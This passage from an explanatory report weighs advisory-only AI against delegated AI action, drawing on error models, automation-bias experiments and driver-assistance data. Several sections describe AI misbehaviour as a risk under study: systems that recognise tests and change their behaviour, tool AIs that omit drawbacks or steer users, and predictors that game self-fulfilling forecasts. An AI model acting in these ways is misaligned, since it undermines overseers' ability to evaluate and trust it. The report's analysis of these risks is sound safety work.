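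The rule follows from the probability that a system with failure rate *p* gets through *n* independent cases without failing, which is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. For small failure rates, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher, the chance of no failures would be below 5%.

| Cases without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures possible in 100,000 later cases |
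|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be much lower. But even one failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*.

An organisation can use the error model to estimate how many error-free cases it needs before delegating a decision. If human reviewers catch 60% of the machine's errors and wrongly override 2% of its correct decisions, about 90 error-free cases would be enough to conclude that its error rate is below the 3.2% threshold. The number rises to about 900 if an error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful override, and to about 9,000 if it does 100 times as much. A small hospital could quickly gather enough evidence to delegate minor decisions, but might never gather enough for the most serious ones.

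Medical researchers use the rule when a trial finds no sign of a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to check first how thoroughly the trial's investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If a hospital's monitoring would detect only half of the software's failures, 3,000 cases with no detected failures support a failure-rate limit of 0.2%, not 0.1%.

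A good overall record may be weak evidence about a particular group. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, explains that researchers can apply the rule to subgroups. If only 60 of the 3,000 heparin cases involved patients who had just had surgery, the limit for those patients is 5%.

The rule fails when cases are not independent. Suppose the 3,000 recommendations concerned only 30 patients, and the software tends to be either always right or always wrong about a given patient. The hospital then has closer to 30 independent cases, which support a limit of about 10%.

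A clean record also stops being reliable evidence of safety when conditions change. Suppose the software miscalculates the time since the last blood test on the night the clocks change. A hospital could record 30,000 clean cases between December and February without discovering the fault, which could then affect every patient on a single night in spring. A new software version or a different type of patient could also make the old record irrelevant.

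Some AI systems may also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, according to evidence cited in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). If a system does this, passing even a large number of tests would be little evidence of how it behaves in use.

### Tool AI and its critics

The error model treats errors as accidents, but AI safety researchers also worry about highly capable systems whose outputs consistently push towards a goal nobody intended. One proposed solution is to build systems that have no such goals and only supply information.

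Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a version of this proposal in 2012. He was criticising the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between a "tool" and an "agent". *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposts the passage, begins with his example of Google Maps, which calculates and displays good routes that the driver is free to ignore.

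*Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which both kinds of system calculate which action would maximise some quantity. A tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while an agent carries out the action.

Karnofsky argued that programmers can separate a calculation from acting on its result, as they do in most existing software. A program that only displays its results is not trying to maximise anything in the world, so it has no reason to trick the user. He thought a very capable tool of this kind would still be extremely useful, even for working out how to make AI safe, and that people should expect advanced AI to take this form by default.

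The claim that a tool has no reason to mislead is disputable. Google Maps can show an entire route, but a plan for reorganising a hospital might have thousands of consequences, and the software must choose a few to show. If its developers train it to write summaries that users find helpful, it may learn to leave out facts that would put users off.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong and warns that an AI tool's summary of a plan might omit an important disadvantage or present the plan in the most attractive light. Branwen adds that users will check a tool less as they come to trust it.

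Branwen mainly argues that agents will replace tools even if tools are safer, because people usually want a result rather than advice on how to get it, and waiting for a person slows the system down. If a human takes up half of a trading system's decision time, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

Branwen also uses the example of "advanced chess", in which people play with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves themselves and used the programs to check for blunders. Later, players left most of the play to the programs but still improved on them by choosing among their suggested moves. From about 2007, human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. In the error model, the programs' error rate had fallen below the threshold.

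Businesses have largely behaved as Branwen predicted, and KPMG's surveys found that deployment of agents was growing quickly. But Branwen accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters could slow the change. California has banned software from refusing medical care, which shows that a legislature can keep a person in charge even where a machine would be cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) broadly agrees with Branwen about economic pressure, although it allows that AI may not strictly need to be an agent to exceed human performance.

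Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system learns faster if it can choose which data to study, how long to think and which experiment to run next. An agent can always behave like a tool by declining to act, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. Branwen acknowledges that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting does not help.

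This argument is stronger against Karnofsky's tool than against an advisory-only cap, because a capped system could still choose its own calculations and propose experiments. ExxonMobil's oil-field assistant, for example, already runs its own database queries while leaving every decision to an engineer. A capped system would be at a disadvantage mainly where it could learn only by acting, such as by adjusting a machine thousands of times to see what happens. Better performance also doesn't make an agent safer, since a more capable agent could pursue an unintended goal more effectively.

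### Steering decisions without acting

Branwen points out that even Google Maps influences the world. So many drivers follow its routes that its advice can change the traffic, and routes that look best for each driver can make everyone's journey slower. *From AGI to ASI* likewise describes a question-answering system as an agent whose actions are text, although such a system has less control over the results than an agent that acts directly.

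Some predictions help cause the outcomes they predict. Suppose an AI system announces a 90% chance that a bank will fail. Depositors withdraw their money and the bank collapses. If the system had announced a 5% chance, depositors would have left their money in the bank and it would have survived, so either forecast would have looked accurate afterwards.

According to *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026), a predictor scored against actual outcomes could improve its score by choosing the self-fulfilling answer that scores best. The paper proposes returning a set of answers instead. This would show that there is a choice, but someone else would still have to make it.

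An adviser could also learn to steer people without anyone intending it. If a hospital retrained the heparin software to maximise the share of its recommendations that doctors accept, the software might learn to recommend what a doctor already had in mind, or to give more persuasive reasons for the same mistakes. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally in a 2026 paper that rewarding a system for its effects on evaluators' preferences encourages outputs that steer people.

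In the error model, persuasion reduces the catch rate. If doctors caught only 5% of the errors and wrongly overrode 0.5% of the correct recommendations, the threshold would be about 9%. An advisory-only cap therefore protects people less against an adviser that is good at making its mistakes convincing than against one whose mistakes they can recognise.

It is uncertain how far an AI adviser could manipulate a competent professional who expected it to try. She can wait, ask a colleague or compare the advice with other evidence, whereas a system that acts directly gives her no such opportunity. But an adviser consulted by a million people could do more damage than an agent that controls one building's heating, even if most of those people ignored its advice.

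### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) try to remove an AI system's incentive to steer people. They identify intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness as the three "pillars" of agency. They argue that an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers of escaping human control, so removing one would prevent most of those dangers. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would have no goals and very limited ways to act, but could be highly intelligent.

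One part of the system would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would estimate the probability that an answer is true by combining the predictions of all plausible theories, giving more weight to simpler ones that fit the data well.

Suppose two theories explain the data equally well. One predicts no risk from a new drug and the other predicts a 20% risk of serious harm. A conventional system might settle on the reassuring theory, but a Scientist AI would report a 10% risk.

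The design also separates what people say from what is true. If a company's website says a product is safe, the training data would record that the company made this claim, and the system would estimate separately whether the claim is true. This should discourage the system from imitating human opinions and from adopting the goals of the people who wrote its training data.

Bengio and colleagues also propose using the system as a guardrail for AI agents. It would estimate the probability that a proposed action causes harm, and the software would block the action if that probability exceeded a limit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. It also recommends adding other, partly independent controls.

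The guardrail could allow an agent to act without a person approving each action, so Scientist AI is not an argument for an advisory-only cap. Bengio and colleagues want to change a system's goals rather than restrict what it may do, as the cap does. Their approach might make delegated action safer.

The 2025 paper acknowledges several ways the plan could go wrong. A user could repeatedly ask the system what would achieve a goal, act on the answers and report the results, which would make it part of an agent. The system might also influence events through self-fulfilling predictions. One proposed remedy is to ask what would happen if the prediction had no effect on the world. That removes the incentive to manipulate, but a bank regulator who plans to publish a forecast also needs to know what will happen after publication.

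The 2026 paper attempts a formal safety argument. During training, the system would learn from a fixed set of data, and developers would never reward it for what happened after people used its answers. The paper then proves, under stated assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All possible predictors can be grouped, before any training, by how well they fit the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, and *C* is the most that training could multiply that share. As an invented example, if *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

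Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is small because serious harm would require many coordinated false answers, which are unlikely to arise by chance. They expect *C* to be small because nothing in the training directly rewards such answers. Critics are most likely to contest these steps. The bound is reassuring only if both numbers are small, and dangerous predictors might share some feature that training happens to favour. Bengio and colleagues suggest testing for this by checking whether signals available during training can identify predictors that stand in for dangerous ones.

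The guarantee also excludes mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. Those are the errors that *a* measures, so a hospital using a Scientist AI would still need to find out how often it was wrong. The paper does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built around the predictor.

Engineering is a further obstacle. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that attempts to make AI safe by design usually depart from the standard way of training the most capable models. The 2025 Scientist AI paper says that researchers had tried its proposed inference methods only on relatively short theories in particular fields. The 2026 paper sets out requirements for converting ordinary text into suitable training data but does not provide a completed method.

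### The argument against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell and colleagues object to "fully autonomous" AI agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They do not propose to take away an AI system's ability to act, and they consider semi-autonomous systems a better balance of benefits and risks. These systems process text, choose between paths, select tools, or decide which steps to take and when to stop.

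They reached this view by reviewing research and product descriptions and asking how greater autonomy affects values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. One of their concerns is that errors accumulate. If an agent has a 2% chance of making a mistake at each of ten independent steps, it will make at least one in about 18% of tasks. Another is that developers can block dangerous functions when they control which code an agent can use, but cannot foresee all the code it might write for itself.

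The paper's conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit is harder to defend, because its review finds that agents can become more useful and efficient as they need less guidance. The paper also reports the opposing views that highly autonomous AI could compensate for human error or help with problems such as climate change, and replies that people should keep some control even over AI with general human abilities. The review does not measure whether the extra risk outweighs the benefits in any particular job.

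The false missile alarm supports human judgement before an irreversible action, but it is a single case, chosen because the people involved judged correctly. It is also weak evidence about whether a person should approve each step of a reversible task. Mitchell and colleagues' position is compatible with graduated autonomy, as long as the agent cannot escape the limits people have set.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) departs further from Karnofsky's idea of a tool. The institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, defines "Tool AI" as AI that people can control with a level of assurance suited to its risk. Such a tool may act by itself. The institute sets the required level of assurance by counting how many of three properties are high in the system: autonomy, generality and intelligence.

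Under this scheme, a system that drives a car but is neither general nor as good as a human expert would need a qualitative safety audit. OpenAI's o3, a general model that the institute considered highly intelligent but not highly autonomous, would need a numerical limit on its risk of causing major harm. The count ignores how many people a particular car could kill, which is a serious weakness. But the scheme can rightly require stronger evidence of safety for a powerful adviser than for a simple machine that acts.

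## Experiments on people deciding with AI advice

In the error model, human review makes a system safer only if the reviewer corrects more errors than she introduces. Experimenters can measure both because they know which advice is wrong. The catch rate is the share of decisions people get right when the advice is wrong, and the wrongful override rate is the share they get wrong when the advice is right. Few studies report these rates directly, but several give enough detail to estimate them.

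### Doctors given wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

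| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when it was wrong (catch rate) | Implied wrongful override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 19% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 18% |

Someone who accepted all 40 suggestions would have been right 70% of the time. On these figures, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced about 71%, so even the best group did barely better than the software.

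The radiologists always read the mammograms with suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many mistakes they would have made without them. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) includes that comparison. Nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On scans where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers gave a rating of unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating in 63% of readings both with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the pattern matches the mammography result.

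Software can also mislead readers by failing to mark a cancer. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a study that tracked readers' eye movements. The median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software missed the cancer, and readers looked at the cancers less often and more briefly. Wrong advice to leave the heparin rate alone might have a similar effect.

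In a larger American trial, Sarah Jabbour of the University of Michigan and colleagues tested systematically flawed software with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 states. The clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (The Hospitalist). Two of the descriptions came without AI, to establish a baseline (Physician's Weekly, 2023).

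Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' baseline accuracy was 73%. Predictions from a standard model raised accuracy by 4.4 percentage points when shown with explanations, which were images highlighting what the model had relied on. Predictions from a systematically biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, which was not a significant improvement.

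These figures show that clinicians gave up correct judgements they would have made alone. They combine judgements about three diseases, so they don't show how often clinicians caught the model's errors. The trial used written cases and a deliberately faulty model, so it cannot show how often hospital software has such a flaw.

### Pairs compared with the better partner

To judge an advisory-only cap, an organisation also needs to know whether a person with AI does better than the AI alone.

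*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It compared results across tasks using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual results. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

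People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but slightly worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In over 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so most of these experiments resemble limiting an AI system to advice.

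Vaccaro and colleagues describe an earlier study in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. People detected fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy alone and 69% with AI, so they would have done better to accept all of the AI's answers. They classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

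The better of the two partners is a demanding standard for comparison, because an organisation may not know in advance which one that is. If it has tested both and the AI is better, the relevant figure is −0.54, which counts against a standing rule that limits the AI to advice. But results varied greatly between experiments, so an average is a poor guide to any particular job.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a medical trial that found a much larger gap. GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023, scored 92% on written diagnostic cases when used alone, while physicians who could consult it scored 76%. Physicians without it scored 74%, and the difference between the two groups of physicians could easily be chance.

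Wrongful override may explain only part of that gap. The physicians chose what to ask GPT-4, whereas the researchers gave it the full case, so some physicians may never have seen the advice that would have helped. The cases also supplied the relevant facts, and gathering those is much of a doctor's work with a real patient.

### A system that slowly fails

A hospital may also rely on its doctors to notice when a reliable system malfunctions. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 participants, whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students.

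Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a recommendation from an AI system that had supposedly been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. The researchers also paired each of the last ten sounds with a visual display of a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

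Afterwards, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) said they had noticed. Average trust ratings fell only from 3.40 to 3.03.

Participants did better at rejecting individual recommendations. In the last block, every recommendation was wrong and participants got 58% of the answers right. Because there were only two possible answers, this means they rejected 58% of the wrong recommendations. In the first block they got 81% right, nine percentage points below the software, so they must have overridden between 10% and 21% of its correct recommendations, depending on how many of the wrong ones they rejected. If they rejected 58% of the wrong ones, as in the last block, they overrode 16% of the correct ones.

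With those rates, the error model predicts that review reduces errors only if the system is wrong more than about 22% of the time. Consistent with this, participants did worse than the system when it was wrong 10% of the time and better when it was wrong 40% of the time or more. But from the second block on, they did worse with the advice than people did without it.

A reviewer can therefore reject many bad recommendations without realising that the system is failing. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better able to detect such failures because they can track results across many patients. A real system would probably fail less abruptly, and perhaps only for some patients, which could make the failure harder to notice. But doctors at a bedside would also have other evidence, such as the patient's symptoms.

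### Cadets, the public and rejected advice

Training might make people better at resisting bad advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had also attended university and were no older than 25. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, using features such as the shape of its tail. They then usually received advice, which they believed came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

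In the easier rounds, when the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and skill at the task. This implies that the cadets caught at most 92% of the wrong advice and the public at most 82%. The true rates are probably lower, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer and had no need to switch.

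Kahn and colleagues also report that participants rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice. Cadets rejected good advice in 44.4% of the rounds counted and accepted bad advice in 3.9%. For the public, the figures were 45.1% and 9.0%. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever made the cadets less likely to accept bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

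However, the 44.4% probably does not measure how often cadets wrongly overrode the AI. The cadets' figures cover 516 rounds, about as many as the easier rounds in which they received any AI advice. The count therefore seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and the AI agreed. A cadet who kept that answer would be counted as rejecting good advice. The figure for bad advice is more reliable, because switching to a wrong answer is always a mistake.

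It is also uncertain how much of the cadets' advantage came from training. They were already more accurate in practice rounds, at 77% compared with 52% for the public. The public took part in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, and the cadets in 2025. The adjusted comparison accounts for practice scores and background in AI, but not for every other difference between West Point cadets and other students.

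### A diagnostic assistant in simulated consultations

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary medical work. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a language model that played the patient. In 140 of them, chosen at random, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

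The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. After statistical adjustment, at least one was right in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. Their first choice was right in 57% of consultations with the assistant and 48% without it, but that difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

In the 140 consultations where doctors could see the assistant's suggestions, its main suggestion was wrong 51 times, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the mistake in 29 of those cases (57%). Some doctors would have made the same mistake without the assistant, so it can't be blamed for all 29 errors. In the other 120 consultations, the assistant ran but doctors couldn't see its suggestions. It was wrong 47 times, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched the mistake in 19 of those cases (40%). The difference was not statistically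 significant.

The doctors probably caught very few of the assistant's wrong suggestions. With the assistant, their first diagnosis was right in 79 consultations, and in 73 it matched a correct suggestion. If all 73 of those diagnoses were right, the doctors corrected at most 6 of the 51 wrong suggestions, a catch rate of 12%. They departed from 16 of the 89 correct suggestions, so their rate of wrongful override was at most 18%.

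The researchers chose difficult cases, and a doctor who cannot solve a case alone is unlikely to replace a wrong diagnosis with the right one. Rates could be much better for ordinary patients. Cusacovich and colleagues also compared the doctors with the assistant alone and found no significant difference, but the study was too small to rule out a large advantage for either.

### Independent judgements with a tie-break

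If people are poor at judging AI advice, an organisation could stop showing it to them. In April 2026, researchers reported a test of a procedure of this kind, which they call a hybrid confirmation tree. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, describe how it works:

1. A person judges the case without seeing the AI's answer, and the AI judges it separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
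3. If they disagree, a second person judges the case, also without AI advice, and the majority wins.

Let *p* be the accuracy of each person and *q* that of the AI. If all their errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure is

*pq* + *p*²(1 − *q*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*q*

The procedure gives the right answer when the first person and the AI are both right, when the two people outvote a wrong AI, and when the AI and the second person outvote a wrong first person. If the people and the AI are each right 80% of the time, the procedure is right 89.6% of the time.

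Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared the procedure with ordinary advice using ten existing datasets, which contained over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, detecting faked videos and predicting whether offenders would be arrested again. The researchers combined people's unaided answers with the AI's to calculate what the procedure would have decided. The procedure was more accurate than ordinary advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall and by between 0.2 and 6.6 points in individual datasets.

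Tie-breakers achieved this by accepting the AI's correct answers more often, although they caught fewer of its errors. When the AI's advice contradicted their own answer, people adopted it in only 34% of cases where the AI was right, but resisted it in 80% of cases where the AI was wrong. Tie-breakers sided with the AI in 71% of disputes where it was right, but against it in only 47% of those where it was wrong. People and software evidently tend to make mistakes on the same cases, contrary to the formula's assumption.

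Based on the averages across the datasets, the AI would be right in roughly 770 of 1,000 cases and wrong in 230. People would initially disagree with it in roughly 210 of the cases where it is right and 130 of those where it is wrong. The table assumes that people who agree with the advice keep their answer.

| | Ordinary advice | Independent judgement with a tie-break |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 104 of 230 | 61 of 230 |
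| Correct AI answers overruled | 139 of 770 | 61 of 770 |
| Final errors | 265 | 230 |
| Implied catch rate | 45% | 27% |
| Implied wrongful override | 18% | 8% |

The procedure mainly stops people from overruling the AI's correct answers. In this reconstruction it results in exactly as many errors as the AI alone, so for these tasks it may let people take part without losing accuracy, but it is not clearly safer than delegating the decision to the AI. If an uncorrected AI error did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a wrongful override, ordinary advice would cause less total harm, despite producing more errors.

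The procedure also needed a second person in roughly 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. If a judgement takes three minutes, 1,000 cases need 50 hours from the first reviewers and, at the average rate of disagreement, another 17 hours from tie-breakers. That may be practical for mammograms, since many screening programmes already use two readers. It would be harder for a night-shift doctor who has to find a colleague before changing a heparin rate.

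Nobody in the datasets worked as a tie-breaker. In a hospital, the second doctor would probably realise that the case was disputed, and might take more care or guess what the software had said. The benefit in a live trial could therefore be larger or smaller.

### How far the results apply

The estimated rates imply that an advisory-only cap reduces errors only when the software is quite poor.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrongful override | Review reduces errors if the system is wrong more than |
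|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 20% | 20% | 51% of the time |
| Very experienced radiologists | 46% | 18% | 28% |
| Physicians and students classifying heart sounds | 58% | 16% | 22% |
| People receiving ordinary advice in the ten datasets | 45% | 18% | 29% |

These thresholds may not suit an organisation's own work without adjustment. Most of the tasks were hard, and participants often had only a picture, a recording or a short text to go on. An engineer who knows a particular well, or a doctor who can examine the patient, might override good advice much less often. The thresholds also treat all errors as equally harmful.

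The experiments contained far more bad advice than most organisations would tolerate. The error rate was 30% in the radiologists' main set of suggestions and up to 100% for the heart sounds. Researchers need many errors to measure a catch rate in a short session, but a doctor who sees one error a month may check less carefully than one who sees three in ten minutes. She may also have learned to trust good advice, so both of her rates could be lower in practice. Invented errors, such as those in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, may be easier or harder to spot than real software's mistakes.

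Hardly any of this research followed people for long. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how behaviour changes as people keep using an algorithm. People may become complacent, tire of alerts, or learn when the software is reliable, and a trial that averages over a single session would miss all three. Long-run evidence has to come mainly from records of systems in use, such as pilots' responses to collision alerts.

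Reviewers may also lose skill. In one before-and-after study that Sánchez describes, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unaided colonoscopies before they began using AI routinely, and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes over the same period might explain the decline. If AI caused it, limiting AI to advice could gradually weaken the human judgement that the limit relies on.

The models were also old by the standards of late 2026, and people's catch and override rates may be different with more accurate software.

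Some evidence suggests that catch rates are low in real clinics as well as in the laboratory. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes a study of a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. Reviewers identified actively harmful recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final notes. The clinicians therefore kept at most 48, or 42%, out of the record. Yet in a later trial with 9,691 patients, the AI made no significant difference to how often treatment failed within 14 days. Some of the harmful advice may have had no effect on patients, or good advice elsewhere may have offset it.

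Sánchez reports on a Swedish breast screening trial of 105,934 women in which readers with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two people. AI support also reduced the reading workload by 44%. This is strong evidence for using AI in screening, but the trial had no group in which AI decided alone, so it cannot show how much the human readers added.

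### Which designs of review helped

Designers have often tried to improve how people review AI advice by telling them more about it. According to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), Dratsch suggested after the mammography experiment showing the probability of each output, teaching users how the system produces its outputs and making them feel accountable for their decisions. But across the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes a study in which AI raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding explanations raised it to 88.5%, not a significant further gain.

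Explanations may be more useful when reviewers later find out whether their decisions were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no feedback on the outcome. When people had explanations but no feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people had both, the combination tended to do better than either alone (*g* = 0.30), although the uncertainty range included no benefit.

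None of these experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. Feedback is also easier to provide in some jobs than in others. A doctor can see from a blood test within hours whether a heparin dose was right, but a recruiter never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

Requiring people to judge a case before seeing the advice did not help in Schlicker and colleagues' experiment. Half of the participants had to commit to an answer first and could then revise it. In the last block, when every recommendation was wrong, they caught 52% of the errors, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation from the start. As the system deteriorated, the first group also lost confidence in their initial answers, even though those answers were no less accurate. They may have blamed themselves for disagreeing with software they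 believed was 96% accurate.

Another option is to show advice only when a doctor is likely to need it. In the simulated consultations, the assistant raised accuracy by 44 percentage points in the hardest quarter of cases and lowered it by 8 points in the easiest. The real contrast is probably smaller, because Cusacovich and colleagues defined difficulty by how badly the unaided doctors had done. Some cases would have counted as hard only because those doctors were unlucky, and would have looked easier on a second attempt.

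Experience made the clearest difference to the catch rate, which was 46% among very experienced radiologists and 20% among inexperienced ones. General training in AI seems to help less reliably. Sánchez cites a trial in which erroneous advice still misled physicians who had received such training.

Organisations have few experts and must decide where to use them. In the tie-break procedure, weak first reviewers paired with a strong tie-breaker were 17 points more accurate than weak reviewers who received ordinary AI advice. With a weak tie-breaker, the procedure was 1 to 3 points less accurate than ordinary advice, depending on the first reviewer's skill.

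## Records of systems that warn and systems that act

The best long-run evidence would come from an AI system that only advises in some places and acts in others, but few deployed AI systems exist in both versions. Older automation in cars, trucks and aircraft does exist in both, with some systems only warning of a collision and others also able to brake, climb or descend by themselves.

Much of this automation is rule-based. An aircraft's collision-avoidance system, for example, compares predicted positions with fixed thresholds. Its record, like that of automation in cars and trucks, is better evidence of how people respond to a machine than of how often a modern AI system makes mistakes.

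### Cars that warn and cars that brake

Forward collision warning alerts a driver who is about to hit the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking usually includes the same warning, and it applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. The driver remains in charge with either system, so the comparison is between advice alone and advice backed by automatic intervention.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, used police reports from 22 states to compare front crash warnings with automatic braking. According to *Front crash prevention slashes police-reported rear-end crashes* (2016), warnings alone cut rear-end crashes by 27% and those with injuries by 20%. Automatic braking cut them by 50% and 56%. These figures were updated to include another carmaker and more crash data.

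If cars with neither system had 1,000 rear-end crashes, they would have 730 with warnings and 500 with automatic braking. Braking therefore prevents almost a third of the crashes that still happen with warnings. It prevents 45% of the injury crashes that still happen with warnings, partly because a car that brakes too late to avoid a crash still hits more slowly.

Jessica Cicchino, who ran the study, mostly compared cars of the same model with and without the optional equipment. She counted only crashes in which the car ran into another vehicle, and adjusted for driver characteristics and where owners kept their cars. But people who pay extra for safety equipment may drive more carefully. Most of the cars with the equipment also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the vehicle ahead and may have prevented some crashes.

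One part of the study reduces the first problem, because Volvo fitted low-speed automatic braking as standard on two models and buyers did not choose it separately. These cars had 41% fewer rear-end crashes than similar cars from other makers, although people who choose a Volvo may also be unusually careful.

Differences in sensors can also distort comparisons between cars that warn and cars that brake. A later study, Cicchino's (2018) *Real-world effects of General Motors Forward Collision Alert and Front Automatic Braking*, found a 17% reduction in rear-end crashes with warnings alone and a 43% reduction with automatic braking. The cars that only warned used a camera that had a range of 60 metres and worked above 25 miles per hour. Those that braked used radar, sometimes with a camera, could detect vehicles about 110 metres away, and worked even at very low speeds. Some of the extra benefit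 may therefore have come from better detection. A fairer test would give every car the same sensors and switch off automatic braking in half of them at random.

### The larger studies

The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from carmakers and the US government. Its first study, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Aukema, Berman and colleagues), combined equipment records for 47 million vehicles with crash reports from 13 states. The results for braking were close to the earlier ones, but those for warnings were less favourable than in the 2016 study.

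| Study | Warning only: all rear-end crashes | Warning only: crashes with injuries | With braking: all rear-end crashes | With braking: crashes with injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIHS, several carmakers | 27% fewer | 20% fewer | 50% fewer | 56% fewer |
| Cicchino, General Motors | 17% fewer | 30% fewer | 43% fewer | 64% fewer |
| Aukema and colleagues | 16% fewer | 19% fewer | 49% fewer | 53% fewer |

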